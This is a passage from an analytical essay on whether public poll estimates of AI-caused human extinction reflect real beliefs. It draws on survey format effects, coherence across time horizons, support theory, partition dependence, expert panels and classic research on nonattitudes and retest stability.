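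The June poll also differed in showing people a statement, signed by prominent figures in the AI industry, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone who read it before choosing a percentage had some reason to choose a higher one. But general worry about AI had barely changed since April. Rethink Priorities estimated that a random person in June would be more worried than a random person in April 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

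None of this makes words a more accurate measure than percentages. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested how well 1,202 people's understanding of probability terms agreed with an official scheme. People agreed with the scheme more when they were given numbers, alone or beside the words, than when they were given words alone. Numbers also helped them tell low probabilities from high ones. But the participants were interpreting someone else's estimate, which is easier than producing their own.

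Errors in percentage answers near zero mostly push the answers up, because there is so little room below. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes this end-of-scale effect. Suppose five people all think the chance is 1%, but errors in using the scale shift their answers by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 percentage points. Since nobody can answer below zero, they say 0%, 0%, 1%, 2% and 3%, and the mean rises to 1.2% while the median stays at 1%. Such errors could inflate Rethink Priorities' mean of 26% even if nobody answered out of fear or protest, but they would not by themselves explain a median of 15%. People's general reluctance to give extreme probabilities could raise the median too.

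### Order, ratios and levels

Some changes of format don't alter the order in which people rank threats. In April 2023, YouGov's respondents rated each threat separately, and nuclear weapons came top while AI came below an asteroid impact. That month, Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single likeliest cause of extinction, and 42% picked nuclear war, 9% an asteroid and 4% AI. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked people in Britain to name three causes without giving them a list. It concluded that AI concerned the British public substantially less than nuclear weapons or the climate.

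Percentages can hide how people rank risks. The graduates in the tournament survey gave nuclear war and AI the same median, 2% by 2100. When most people think both risks are small and answer in whole numbers, they have few numbers to choose from.

The ratios between people's answers may be more stable across response formats than the answers themselves, though the only evidence is a single pair of medians. Similarly, Kahneman and colleagues found that people who answered in dollars without a modulus (a reference value for the scale) agreed on which cases were worse but used the scale very differently. The percentages could still express beliefs. Someone may believe that extinction is very unlikely, and that AI accounts for about half of the danger, without knowing whether "very unlikely" means 2% or 1 in 30 million. That belief is vague, but it is still about how likely extinction is, and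 it would be false if AI were more likely than not to kill everyone.

The direction of the change also counts against fear or protest as the explanation for the typical graduate's 2%. People using the odds form could have expressed alarm by writing 1 in 5, yet at least half of them put the risk from AI at 1 in 30 million or lower. A dismissive attitude fits better, since someone who likes AI or finds the question silly could choose a tiny number, but someone who sincerely believes the risk is tiny could do the same. For the typical respondent, the simplest explanation seems to be a vague belief that extinction is very unlikely, poorly translated into numbers.

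It may not hold for the people who give high answers, who have the most influence on the mean. The medians don't show whether graduates who first said 50% later wrote 1 in 2 or 1 in 2 million. If most of them wrote 1 in 2, they have a firm belief or attitude that the typical respondent lacks. If most wrote 1 in 2 million, even high percentages depend on the response format.

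## Coherence across time horizons and lists of causes

A person's estimate that humanity has a 20% chance of extinction can be checked against her other answers, even though it can't yet be checked against the facts. Her probability for the next fifty years should be at least as high as her probability for the next ten, and her probability for all causes together should be at least as high as her probability for AI alone. Answers that fit together under the rules of probability are called coherent. Coherence is a modest standard, since coherent answers can still be badly wrong.

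### The rules and the arithmetic

Extinction can't be less likely over a longer period than over a shorter one it contains, because anything that happens by 2036 has also happened by 2076. Extinction from a single cause can't be more likely than extinction from all causes together. If a form divides the future into separate outcomes, such as extinction from AI, extinction from anything else, and survival, their probabilities must add up to 100%.

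The last rule applies only if the outcomes don't overlap. If an AI system starts a nuclear war that kills everyone, a respondent might count it under both AI and nuclear war. Her figures for the two can then add up to more than her total without any mistake on her part.

De Finetti defended such rules by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose a man puts the chance of a flood in his house at 10% this year and 5% this decade. He should be willing to buy a ticket for £10 that pays £100 if the house floods this year, and to sell a ticket for £5 that pays £100 if it floods this decade. He is immediately £5 down. If the house floods this year, the two £100 payouts cancel out, and if it first floods later in the decade, he loses another £100.

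The rules of probability only loosely constrain how fast the chance of extinction should rise over longer periods. Suppose a respondent gives AI a 3% chance of ending humanity in the next 10 years. If the risk is the same in every decade, humanity has a 97% chance of surviving each one, so the chance of extinction within 50 years is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. Multiplying 3% by five gives 15%, which is close, but this shortcut fails for larger risks. With a 30% risk per decade, it gives 150%, when the correct answer is about 83%.

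The 14% depends on a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of extinction in the next year, given survival so far, never changes. A respondent can reasonably reject that. He may think that the first machines cleverer than people will either kill everyone within ten years or prove safe, in which case 3% for ten years and 3% for fifty is coherent. Or he may expect no such machines until the 2050s, and say 0.1% and 14%. Only a decline, such as 3% for ten years and 2% for fifty, is incoherent, because the fifty years include the first ten. Giving the same figure for both periods is suspicious, because most people who do so probably don't have a theory that would justify it in mind.

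### What happens when the horizon lengthens

In the April 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, an estimated 9% of US adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely in the next 10 years, compared with 22% for the next 50. The hazard calculation would turn 9% into 38%, but it doesn't apply to these figures because they are shares of people rather than probabilities, so the lower figure of 22% isn't evidence of incoherence. The horizon did matter to some respondents. The share who said "not at all likely" was 20 points lower for the longer period, so at least a fifth of people gave a higher answer for it. The rest may have chosen the same answer twice, and some of them had good reason to, since 1% and 5% can both count as "not at all likely".

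A study from July 2018 asked for percentages. An intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, recruited 395 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and asked each of them for the chance of human extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports these results:

| | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
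| Median answer | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Mean answer | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Share who said 0% | 34% | 20% | 7% |
| Share who said 1% or less | 58% | 36% | 19% |
| Share who said 50% or more | 6% | 13% | 30% |

The same people answered all three questions, so at least 39% of them must have given a probability of 1% or less for 50 years and a higher one for 500. Not all respondents, then, can have been using the scale to report the same level of dread each time.

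It is harder to tell how sensibly the answers rose. Taken as one person's answers, the three medians imply a yearly risk of about 1 in 5,000 for the first 50 years, 1 in 1,200 for the next 50 and 1 in 2,300 for the four centuries after that. A reader of the study noticed that the risk was highest in the middle period and guessed that this came from rules of thumb about numbers. He also wondered whether discussion of climate change, which is often about the period 50 to 100 years ahead, had drawn people's attention to those years.

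The means, by contrast, imply a yearly risk of about 1 in 600 throughout the first century and roughly a quarter of that afterwards. But a drop like this can appear even if no respondent expects the danger to decline. If one person thinks extinction is impossible and another gives it a 50% chance in every half-century, their mean is 25% for 50 years, 37.5% for 100 and almost exactly 50% for 500. The mean levels off because the second person's figure approaches 100% while the first person's stays at zero.

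Averages can also be coherent when some individuals' answers are not. If three respondents say 1%, 5% and 10% for 50 years, and then 8%, 20% and 5% respectively for 100 years, the median rises from 5% to 8% while the third person's answer halves. The study didn't report how many people gave a lower figure for a longer period.

It did test one change of wording. Some participants read that humans would "go extinct" and others that they would "be wiped out". The second phrase is more violent, so someone who answers from feeling might give it a higher number, but the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. The test was weak, because with about 200 people in each group and answers this scattered, it could easily have missed a gap of four percentage points between the means for 100 years. The two phrases also may not feel very different.

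Participants also rated their confidence in each figure from 0 to 100. The median was 80 for the 50-year answer and 57 for the 500-year answer, and the most common rating for every horizon was 100. Yet 49 people volunteered that they rarely or never thought about extinction. To reconcile these findings, one reader suggested that someone who considers extinction very unlikely might enter 1% because it feels like the bottom of the scale, then report great confidence because she is sure it's very unlikely.

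### Coherence that the questionnaire produces

Seeing three horizons in one sitting makes it easy to keep the answers consistent, so the rise in the 2018 study doesn't prove that participants had a view beforehand. In 2003, the behavioural economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec called this problem "coherent arbitrariness". They played people an unpleasant noise and asked whether they would listen to it again for a certain sum, which was low for some and high for others. People then named the payments they would want for noises of different lengths. Those who had first considered the high sum asked for more, but both groups wanted more money for longer noises. A replication published in 2014 found a weaker effect of the first sum. Still, a respondent could pick 5% for 50 years almost at random and then work out the other answers from it.

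Mechanical Turk participants saw the three horizons in random order, so their first answers could show what people say before they have anything to compare them with. Using only those answers leaves about 130 people per horizon. One reader pointed this out and predicted that people who began with 50 years would give higher figures for the longer periods than people who began with 500. The study's write-up doesn't include this comparison.

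The graduates surveyed alongside the 2022 tournament also gave probabilities for several dates. Their median chance of extinction from AI was 0.001% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, while the tournament's AI experts gave 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%. For nuclear war, the graduates' medians were 1%, 1% and 2%. They evidently thought of AI as a future danger and nuclear war as a present one. This distinction is reasonable, and a general feeling of alarm would not produce it. However, the questions came with background information that included earlier expert estimates where these existed, and the graduates may have followed them.

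YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 British adults how many years it would be until humans died out, a format in which nobody could contradict themselves. Of the respondents, 3% said less than 100 years, 12% said 101 to 500 and 10% said 501 to 1,000, so the share expecting extinction rises from 3% within a century to 15% within 500 years and 25% within 1,000. The format guarantees this consistency, so it isn't evidence that the respondents' beliefs are coherent. Someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction this century may still expect humanity to last ten thousand years, and the form would record only the ten thousand years. Answers also differed by party. YouGov noted that 31% of Conservative voters thought humans would never die out, compared with 17% of Labour voters.

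The age pattern in YouGov's April 2023 poll of Americans is more informative about feeling. Overall, 18% thought the end of the human race at least somewhat likely within a decade, and 51% within a millennium. Adults under 30 were more than twice as likely as people over 64 to be concerned about it (62% against 29%) and to expect it within a decade (30% against 13%), but the difference in expectations narrowed at longer horizons. Younger adults therefore seem to have thought the danger was closer, because if they had simply been voicing greater alarm, they should have stayed about as far ahead at every horizon.

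### Why naming a cause raises its number

Answers to the same poll appear to break the rule about single causes. While 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it, and 46% that AI would. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific story more likely than a general event that includes it. That is a little too strong, because respondents reported concern rather than probabilities. In an experiment that Eric Johnson and his colleagues published in 1993, people offered to pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against death from any cause. Terrorism is easier to picture than "any cause", and the prospect of nuclear war may similarly worry people who feel little about "the end of the human race".

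The poll's likelihood questions come closer to a real test of coherence. While 70% of respondents thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end humanity, only 51% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years. But the question about nuclear weapons had no time limit, so someone who expects nuclear war to end humanity more than a thousand years from now could consistently be in the first group and not the second.

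Comparing different surveys also shows an apparent violation. In Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll, the median chance of extinction from AI alone by 2100 was 15%. In the 2018 study, the median chance of extinction from any cause in the next 100 years was 5%, and the median among the 2022 graduates was also 5%. Different people gave these answers, and ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so each person may have been consistent. Still, a question about AI alone would probably get a high number even if opinion had not changed.

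The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why in 1994 with support theory. They proposed that people judge the description of an event rather than the event itself. A description brings evidence to mind, and the strength of that evidence is its support, written *s*. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

People tend to give a category a higher total probability when a question splits it into named parts, because the names remind them of possibilities they had overlooked or make the possibilities more vivid. When Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students what share of deaths in the United States came from natural causes, the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

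Suppose a respondent gives "humanity survives" a support of 90 and "humanity dies out" a support of 10, so she puts the chance of extinction at 10%. A pollster then lists nuclear war, AI, a pandemic, climate change and "something else", which have supports of 5, 4, 4, 3 and 4 for her. These add up to 20. If support for survival stays at 90, her estimate rises to 20 out of 110, or 18%, although the only new information she has is the pollster's list of causes.

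By contrast, people give too little probability to causes that a list leaves out. In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When they removed several of the main branches, the probability people gave to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to about 47% to cover the missing causes, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

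### A pull towards equal shares

The way a question divides the possibilities affects people's answers even when everyone knows what the possibilities are, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people for the chance that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the coming week, and others for the chance that the week's hottest day would be Sunday. Although both questions describe the same event, people gave higher probabilities with the first wording, which suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hotter or it isn't), than with the second, which suggests seven.

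Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) called this partition dependence, where a partition is a division of the possible outcomes into categories. They argued that people start by giving every category the same probability and then don't adjust enough for what they know. In their five studies, the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading specialists in decision analysis showed it.

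The effect on an extinction poll could be large. Suppose a woman believes there is a 2% chance of extinction this century, with AI accounting for half of that. Each answer she gives is a weighted average of her belief (90%) and an even split (10%). This is a simplified version of Fox and Clemen's idea, and the weights are invented.

| Choices on the form | Her answer for AI | Her total for extinction |
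|---|---|---|
| AI ends humanity, or it doesn't | 5.9% | |
| Humanity dies out, or it survives | | 6.8% |
| Five causes, or survival | 2.6% | 10.1% |
| Nine causes, or survival | 1.9% | 10.8% |

In the first row, for example, she gives nine-tenths of 1% plus a tenth of 50%, or 5.9%. As the list gets longer, her total goes up and her figure for AI goes down. Depending on the list's length, a journalist could report that she puts the risk from AI at 6% or at 2%, though she has no strong feelings about AI.

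No one has randomly assigned members of the public to short or long lists of causes and asked for their probabilities of extinction. The closest evidence is about which causes people pick. When Rethink Priorities asked people in Britain to write down three likely causes, an estimated 9% mentioned AI. In a YouGov poll that offered a list, about 17% picked AI or robots. Climate change fell from 58% when people wrote their own answers to 38% on the list. Nearly all of Rethink Priorities' respondents named three causes, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two on average. This difference would lower most of YouGov's figures, which makes the rise for AI more striking. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. If the second explanation is right, they already had a belief about AI but withheld it when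 answering the open question.

Limiting people to three answers can also make a party difference over climate change look like a difference in attitudes to AI. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the issue wasn't in the party's manifesto. They were much less likely than others to name climate change, and Rethink Priorities points out that this left them an answer to use on something else. On the other hand, some choices may be statements of loyalty. In the American poll of April 2023, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to pick climate change as the most likely cause of extinction, and Republicans were more likely to pick nuclear war. One of the researchers wondered in a comment whether people were picking what a good person on their side is supposed to pick. Democrats and Republicans could equally well have different beliefs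 about the climate.

### LEAP and the share of risk that comes from AI

To check whether someone's probability of extinction from AI is no higher than her probability of extinction from any cause, a researcher needs both figures from the same person. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, collects such pairs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public.

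They usually report medians, but they switch to means when respondents have to divide 100% among several scenarios, because medians needn't add up to 100%. Suppose three people divide 100% among survival, extinction from AI and extinction from something else. The first answers 90, 10 and 0, the second 90, 0 and 10, and the third 80, 10 and 10. Each person's answers add up to 100, but the medians are 90, 10 and 10, which add up to 110. A newspaper that adds up a poll's medians could therefore wrongly report that the public's answers were incoherent.

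In LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, respondents estimated the chance of a catastrophe severe enough to kill over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for catastrophes caused by AI. These are 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, and 0.08%, 1% and 2% if progress is slow. Read as one person's view, the rapid-progress figures imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year afterwards.

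The experts' median probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, again assuming rapid progress, was 15%. The institute also calculated AI's share of each respondent's total, and the experts' median share was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it's slow. Some thought AI was now so entangled with every other danger that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, while others thought the main non-AI dangers were large in themselves. So even experts whose own answers are consistent disagree about which catastrophes count as "caused by AI".

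The institute's report does not give these ratios for the public. They would be the most direct evidence, since a ratio above 100% is incoherent. The only figure the report gives for the public is the probability of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The public put this at 35%, compared with 62% for the median expert and 70% for the median superforecaster. Members of the public could have used the survey to sound an alarm by giving a higher probability than the experts, but they typically didn't.

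The public's probability falls by little more than half, from that 35% to the 15% chance of extinction from AI in the 2023 poll, as the death toll rises from 50 to eight billion. The median expert's probability of a disaster by 2050 falls from 62% to at most 5% when the toll rises to a tenth of humanity. The public's pattern resembles people's indifference to how many birds a net would save. But the two lay figures come from different people, three years apart, and the extinction question allowed another 50 years. Asking one group about both disasters with the same deadline would settle whether the public's probability really falls so little.

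### When a broken rule points to an attitude

Someone whose answers break a rule of probability hasn't reported precise beliefs about both events, but she may still have vague ones. Suppose a woman thinks the chance of extinction is between 1% and 20% by 2050, and a little higher by 2100. She answers 15% for 2050 and, several questions later, 8% for 2100. Both answers reflect her vague beliefs rather than her feelings about extinction.

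The number of violations is weak evidence of whether people took the horizon into account. If they were guessing and the horizon made no difference, about half of those who gave two different figures would give the lower one for the longer period. A much smaller proportion would mean that the horizon had some influence. People expressing a steady feeling should give the same figure twice, at least in a single sitting. But a person who says 0% twice may believe that extinction is impossible, and one who says 1% twice may be rounding, though an answer of 30% for both ten years and a hundred is harder to explain in these ways.

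Answers that varied with people's feelings about AI but not with the time horizon would be a much stronger sign of an attitude. For example, people who detest AI might give 30% for both ten and fifty years, while people who like it give 2% for both. Feelings would then explain almost all the variation in the answers. If those who detest AI instead gave 8% for ten years and 30% for fifty, they might be biased, but they would seem to be estimating a risk.

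The researcher would also have to rule out the possibility that respondents are bad at thinking about long periods. She could ask them about something few people have feelings about, such as a huge volcanic eruption. If their answers don't change with the time horizon for volcanoes either, the problem is arithmetic. If this happens only for AI, feeling is the more likely explanation.

No published study has run this test on lay estimates of extinction. The 2018 study collected each person's estimates over three horizons but didn't measure their feelings about any particular cause. Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll has more of the necessary data. It covered extinction from AI within 10 and 50 years, worry, and whether AI would do more good than harm. In the published analysis, worry was associated with expecting extinction within 50 years, but more strongly with expecting AI to do more harm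 than good overall. The analysis didn't compare how much worried and unworried people changed their answers between the two periods. The 2,444 people's responses would allow a rough comparison, although a scale of words will miss many small changes.

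## Whether the same people give the same answer twice

If a pollster asks the same people in March and again in June for the chance that AI will cause human extinction, the national average can stay the same even if every person changes their answer.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 80% | 20% |
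| June | 80% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 20% |

All ten have changed their answers, some by a lot, yet the mean is 20% both times and the median is 11% both times. Someone who saw only these averages would think opinion had not moved. Similarly, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned in April 2023 that AI will end the human race, and 45% were three years later. Those figures could come from a public with settled views or from one that makes up new answers each time.

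Researchers can only tell these apart with a panel, which interviews the same people more than once. They usually report a retest correlation, the correlation between people's first and second answers. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first answer does not help predict the second. For the ten people above it is −0.6, because those who gave high answers the first time gave low ones the second time.

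### Empty minds or poor questions

The University of Michigan interviewed the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Converse reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that on a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing coins.

Converse did not think the rest had changed their minds. If opinions drift, answers four years apart should agree less than answers two years apart. A two-year correlation of 0.8, for example, would fall to about 0.64 over four years. But people's 1960 answers correlated as strongly with their 1956 answers as with their 1958 answers. The national totals also hardly changed. Smith (1981) points out in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the dispute, that if people had changed their minds, changes in one direction would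 have had to cancel changes in the other almost perfectly.

Converse proposed instead that some people had fixed views and everyone else answered at random. If six people in 20 have fixed views and the other 14 toss a coin each time, about seven of the 14 will give the same answer twice. Adding the six with fixed views gives the observed 13.

Three interviews allow a stricter test. If 20 of 100 people have fixed views and the other 80 answer at random, 40 people should switch sides between the first and second interviews. Only people answering at random ever switch, so half of those 40 should switch again at the third interview. The 60 who didn't switch are the 20 with fixed views and 40 who happened to give the same random answer twice, so 20 of the 60 should switch at the third interview. Converse tested this on a question about whether the government or private companies should provide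 things like housing and electric power. The answers fitted almost perfectly, and implied that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion. The other questions fitted less well, which he attributed to a small third group who really had changed their minds.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the panel and estimated that vague questions caused nearly all of the inconsistency in people's answers. For example, a voter with a steady, lukewarm view of foreign aid may find that neither "agree" nor "not sure" quite fits, and choose differently each time.

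The correction for measurement error works by comparing the three correlations. In a simple version that David Heise published in 1969 (Achen's assumptions differ somewhat), the reliability of a question is the share of the variation in answers that reflects people's real opinions, and

reliability = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃, and stability from the first interview to the second = *r*₁₃ / *r*₂₃,

where *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. Suppose the correlations are 0.4 from one interview to the next and 0.32 from the first to the third. Then the reliability is 0.5 and the stability is 0.8, so real opinions changed only a little and the question garbled them. If the third correlation is also 0.4, the reliability falls to 0.4 and the stability rises to 1. On this reading nobody's opinion changed at all.

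Equal correlations at every interval also led Converse to conclude that most people had no opinion. His 20 people with fixed views and 80 coin-tossers would produce a correlation of 0.2 between any two interviews, if the 20 were evenly divided. From these correlations, the formula gives a reliability of 0.2 and a perfect stability of 1. The correction can't settle the dispute because it assumes that each coin-tosser has a steady neutral opinion, which the question measures very badly.

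Converse had anticipated the complaint that his questions were vague. He picked out people who had raised a subject unprompted in the open-ended parts of their interviews, and found that their answers to the standard question on it were far more stable, nearly as stable as party loyalty. A question that gets stable answers from people who care about an issue can't be hopelessly vague. But Achen found that the amount of error hardly depended on what kind of person was answering, which counts against the view that ignorance makes answers unstable.

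### Divided minds, and knowing what goes with what

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both accounts. According to Zaller's sampling theory, most people hold opposing considerations on most issues, so their answers vary even though they have thoughts about the subject. One of their examples is Vincent Sartori, whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed at length. He thought the rich were mostly undeserving and was also angry at welfare cheats. He could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes, so he had no single opinion on it that a survey could measure.

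Their figures come from Americans who answered the same questions in January and June 1980. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, when about 30% would have done so by chance, which looks nearly as unstable as Converse's result. But most of the movement was into and out of the middle of the scale or "unsure", which fits people who are torn better than people who answer at random. On relations with Russia, 13% switched between wanting cooperation and wanting a tougher line, and 10% switched sides on government services.

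Freeder, Lenz and Turney argue in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2019) that Achen found so little difference between kinds of people because earlier researchers had measured the wrong sort of knowledge. General political knowledge made only a modest difference in a panel from 1972 to 1976, where the retest correlation rose from 0.57 among the least knowledgeable fifth to 0.67 among the most. Knowing which side the presidential candidates took on the issues in question mattered much more. People who placed the candidates correctly on all four economic issues had a retest correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.36 for those who got all four wrong. Only 8% were in the first group, while 35% were in the second.

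Freeder and colleagues averaged people's answers to four questions, which should remove much of the error that Achen blamed for unstable answers. Across their four-question panels in the United States and Britain, averaging raised the typical correlation over time from 0.45 to 0.62, but it was still 0.82 for the best informed and only 0.34 for the worst informed. They conclude that 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. Vague questions add noise, but most of the instability seems to be in people's opinions.

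This evidence doesn't settle whether people would give stable answers about extinction from AI. American parties have no standard position on how likely it is, and Harris and Trump voters gave fairly similar answers in the Politico poll, so few people can keep their answers consistent by remembering what their side thinks. But people who didn't know the parties' positions still held moderately stable views on abortion, where they could rely on gut feeling, and the idea of machines killing everyone may provoke a gut feeling too. The comparison is also limited because all these studies asked what the government should do and none asked for a probability.

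### Repeated answers about AI

The closest thing to a retest on AI comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In mid-2025, its members gave probabilities for how important a technology AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. They answered again in April and May 2026. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

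The public's figure doesn't necessarily mean that their views are settled, as the table of ten people shows. The institute also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level. It is unclear from the post whether these shares include the public. One level is a wide margin, since it separates electricity from credit cards and all three groups' averages lie within one level of each other. The post gives no retest correlation. The forecasts also concern a technology's importance rather than extinction, and a technology could reach level 10 by killing everyone or by curing every disease.

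Other surveys of AI risk did not interview people a second time. The Sentience Institute runs a multi-year survey on AI, but it asked about AI safety only once, in a 2023 supplement with 1,099 US adults. The graduates in the 2022 tournament survey gave extinction probabilities twice, but on different forms, so any change in their answers could reflect unstable views, the switch to odds, or both.

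Questions on other subjects give some idea of what to expect.

| What people answered | Time between | Same answer | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey | 2 weeks | 80% | |
| Numerical questions in the same survey | 2 weeks | | 0.79 |
| Choices in five economic games | 2 weeks | 53% | 0.44 |
| Willingness to take financial risks, on four levels | 2 years | 59% | 0.47 |

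The first three rows come from 200 people who answered twice for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), and the last from 3,712 American households in *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026). The financial question is a useful comparison because people have some experience of saving and can answer from what they know about themselves. If their two answers correlate at only 0.47, a correlation of 0.4 for extinction over two years would be unremarkable, and anything above 0.7 would suggest that people hold a stable view. The results for the economic games are a reason not to assume that people's choices are more consistent than their survey answers.

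A few extreme answers can also make percentages look more stable than they are. Suppose ten people are asked twice. Nine choose between 1% and 5% at random each time, and by chance all nine switch, while the tenth says 90% both times. If five of the nine began at 1%, the ordinary correlation is 0.99 because of the one extreme answer. The correlation between people's ranks, which ignores how far apart the answers are, is −0.33. Extinction estimates have a similar long tail, so a high retest correlation could be due to a handful of people who give high estimates both times.

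### People who would rather not say

A survey can also look for nonattitudes by explicitly offering "don't know" as an option. Smith reports that this typically adds 20 to 25 percentage points to the share who choose it. When the General Social Survey asked Americans in 1978 to place themselves between liberal and conservative, 4.7% said they didn't know when the option wasn't offered, and 22.4% when it was. The gap is roughly similar between the 18% who told YouGov they were "not sure" about AI ending the human race and the about 2% who gave Quinnipiac no answer.

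People can answer a question without understanding it. In a 1956 study of adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, between 14% and 47% of those who couldn't define a term in a question still gave an opinion on it. Gallup later found that 96% of Americans had a view on how important a balanced budget was, though 25% didn't know whether the budget was balanced. Among those who thought a balanced budget was very important, 65% knew that the budget was unbalanced, compared with 85% of those who thought it unimportant.

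On extinction, though, people may answer "don't know" after careful thought. Someone who has read the arguments for years and thinks the probability lies anywhere between 1% and 50% might well choose "don't know", while someone who has never thought about it writes 10%. Excluding the "don't know" answers would then drop the first person, who has a belief, and keep the second, whose answer is a nonattitude.

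The average depends partly on how people without a view answer. If 80% of respondents sincerely put the chance of extinction at 2% and the other 20% pick numbers evenly between 0% and 100%, the mean is 11.6%, nearly six times the sincere answer. If everyone with a view says less than 15%, evenly spread guessing can't by itself produce both Rethink Priorities' median of 15% and its mean of 26%. About 59% of respondents would have to guess to produce that median, and the mean would then be at least 29%. But people without a view may prefer low numbers or write 50% to mean "no idea", which would change the result.

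Asking people how confident they are in their estimates has not given encouraging results so far. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject rated their confidence at an average of 2.72 out of 5 beforehand. The online workers in the 2018 survey were far more confident of their 50-year answers, although some of them rarely or never thought about extinction. The two surveys asked about different risks, but even without that difference, a confidence rating is another survey answer with the same weaknesses as the probability itself. Confidence ratings would be more useful if confident people repeated their probabilities and unconfident people did not, which only a panel could establish.

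### Naming AI without a prompt

Like Converse, the Existential Risk Observatory looks for people who raise a subject themselves. Its open question counts as aware anyone who names AI among three possible causes of extinction. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" doesn't. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. The Observatory reports that a 2026 survey found 34%, and suspects that faster progress and a summer of news about misbehaving AI systems caused the rise.

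With samples of only 300 people, the true size of the last ten-point rise could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. The organisation calls its method rough and doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful alone, because some participants don't take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves. It also recruits through Prolific, and *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found substantial differences in attitudes to AI between a Prolific sample and a nationally representative one. The upward trend is more believable than any single figure, provided that Prolific's members haven't changed much.

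In a discussion below the December 2025 results, the Existential Risk Observatory said it had also asked people for a probability of extinction, and that many "would just give a number (sometimes high)" even if they didn't see AI as an existential risk at all. This is close to describing a nonattitude. The remark is an informal impression without counts, but it comes from people who had read both kinds of answer.

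A critic in the same discussion objected that someone may know the arguments about AI but think other dangers are more likely. The reply was that very few people have three other serious extinction worries. This is hard to reconcile with the British survey by Rethink Priorities, in which nearly everyone filled all three spaces and the most common entries were climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. People may list a third danger only because the form has a third line, but that still leaves no space for AI. So an unknown number of the 66% who don't name AI do have a view about it.

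### What a retest could and couldn't show

If a woman says 20% in March, 2% in June and 60% in September, with no news to explain it, her 20% was not a settled belief. It was probably not a settled attitude either, because a lasting dislike of AI ought to have kept her number up. She may have been guessing. She may also, like Sartori, have had several conflicting thoughts. In that case, each answer was sincere when she gave it, and an average over many interviews would be more informative than any one of them. Smith apparently took Converse's nonattitudes to include honest opinions formed on the spot by people with no prior view, but was unsure whether they also include the weak or confused thoughts of someone who already had some feeling about the issue.

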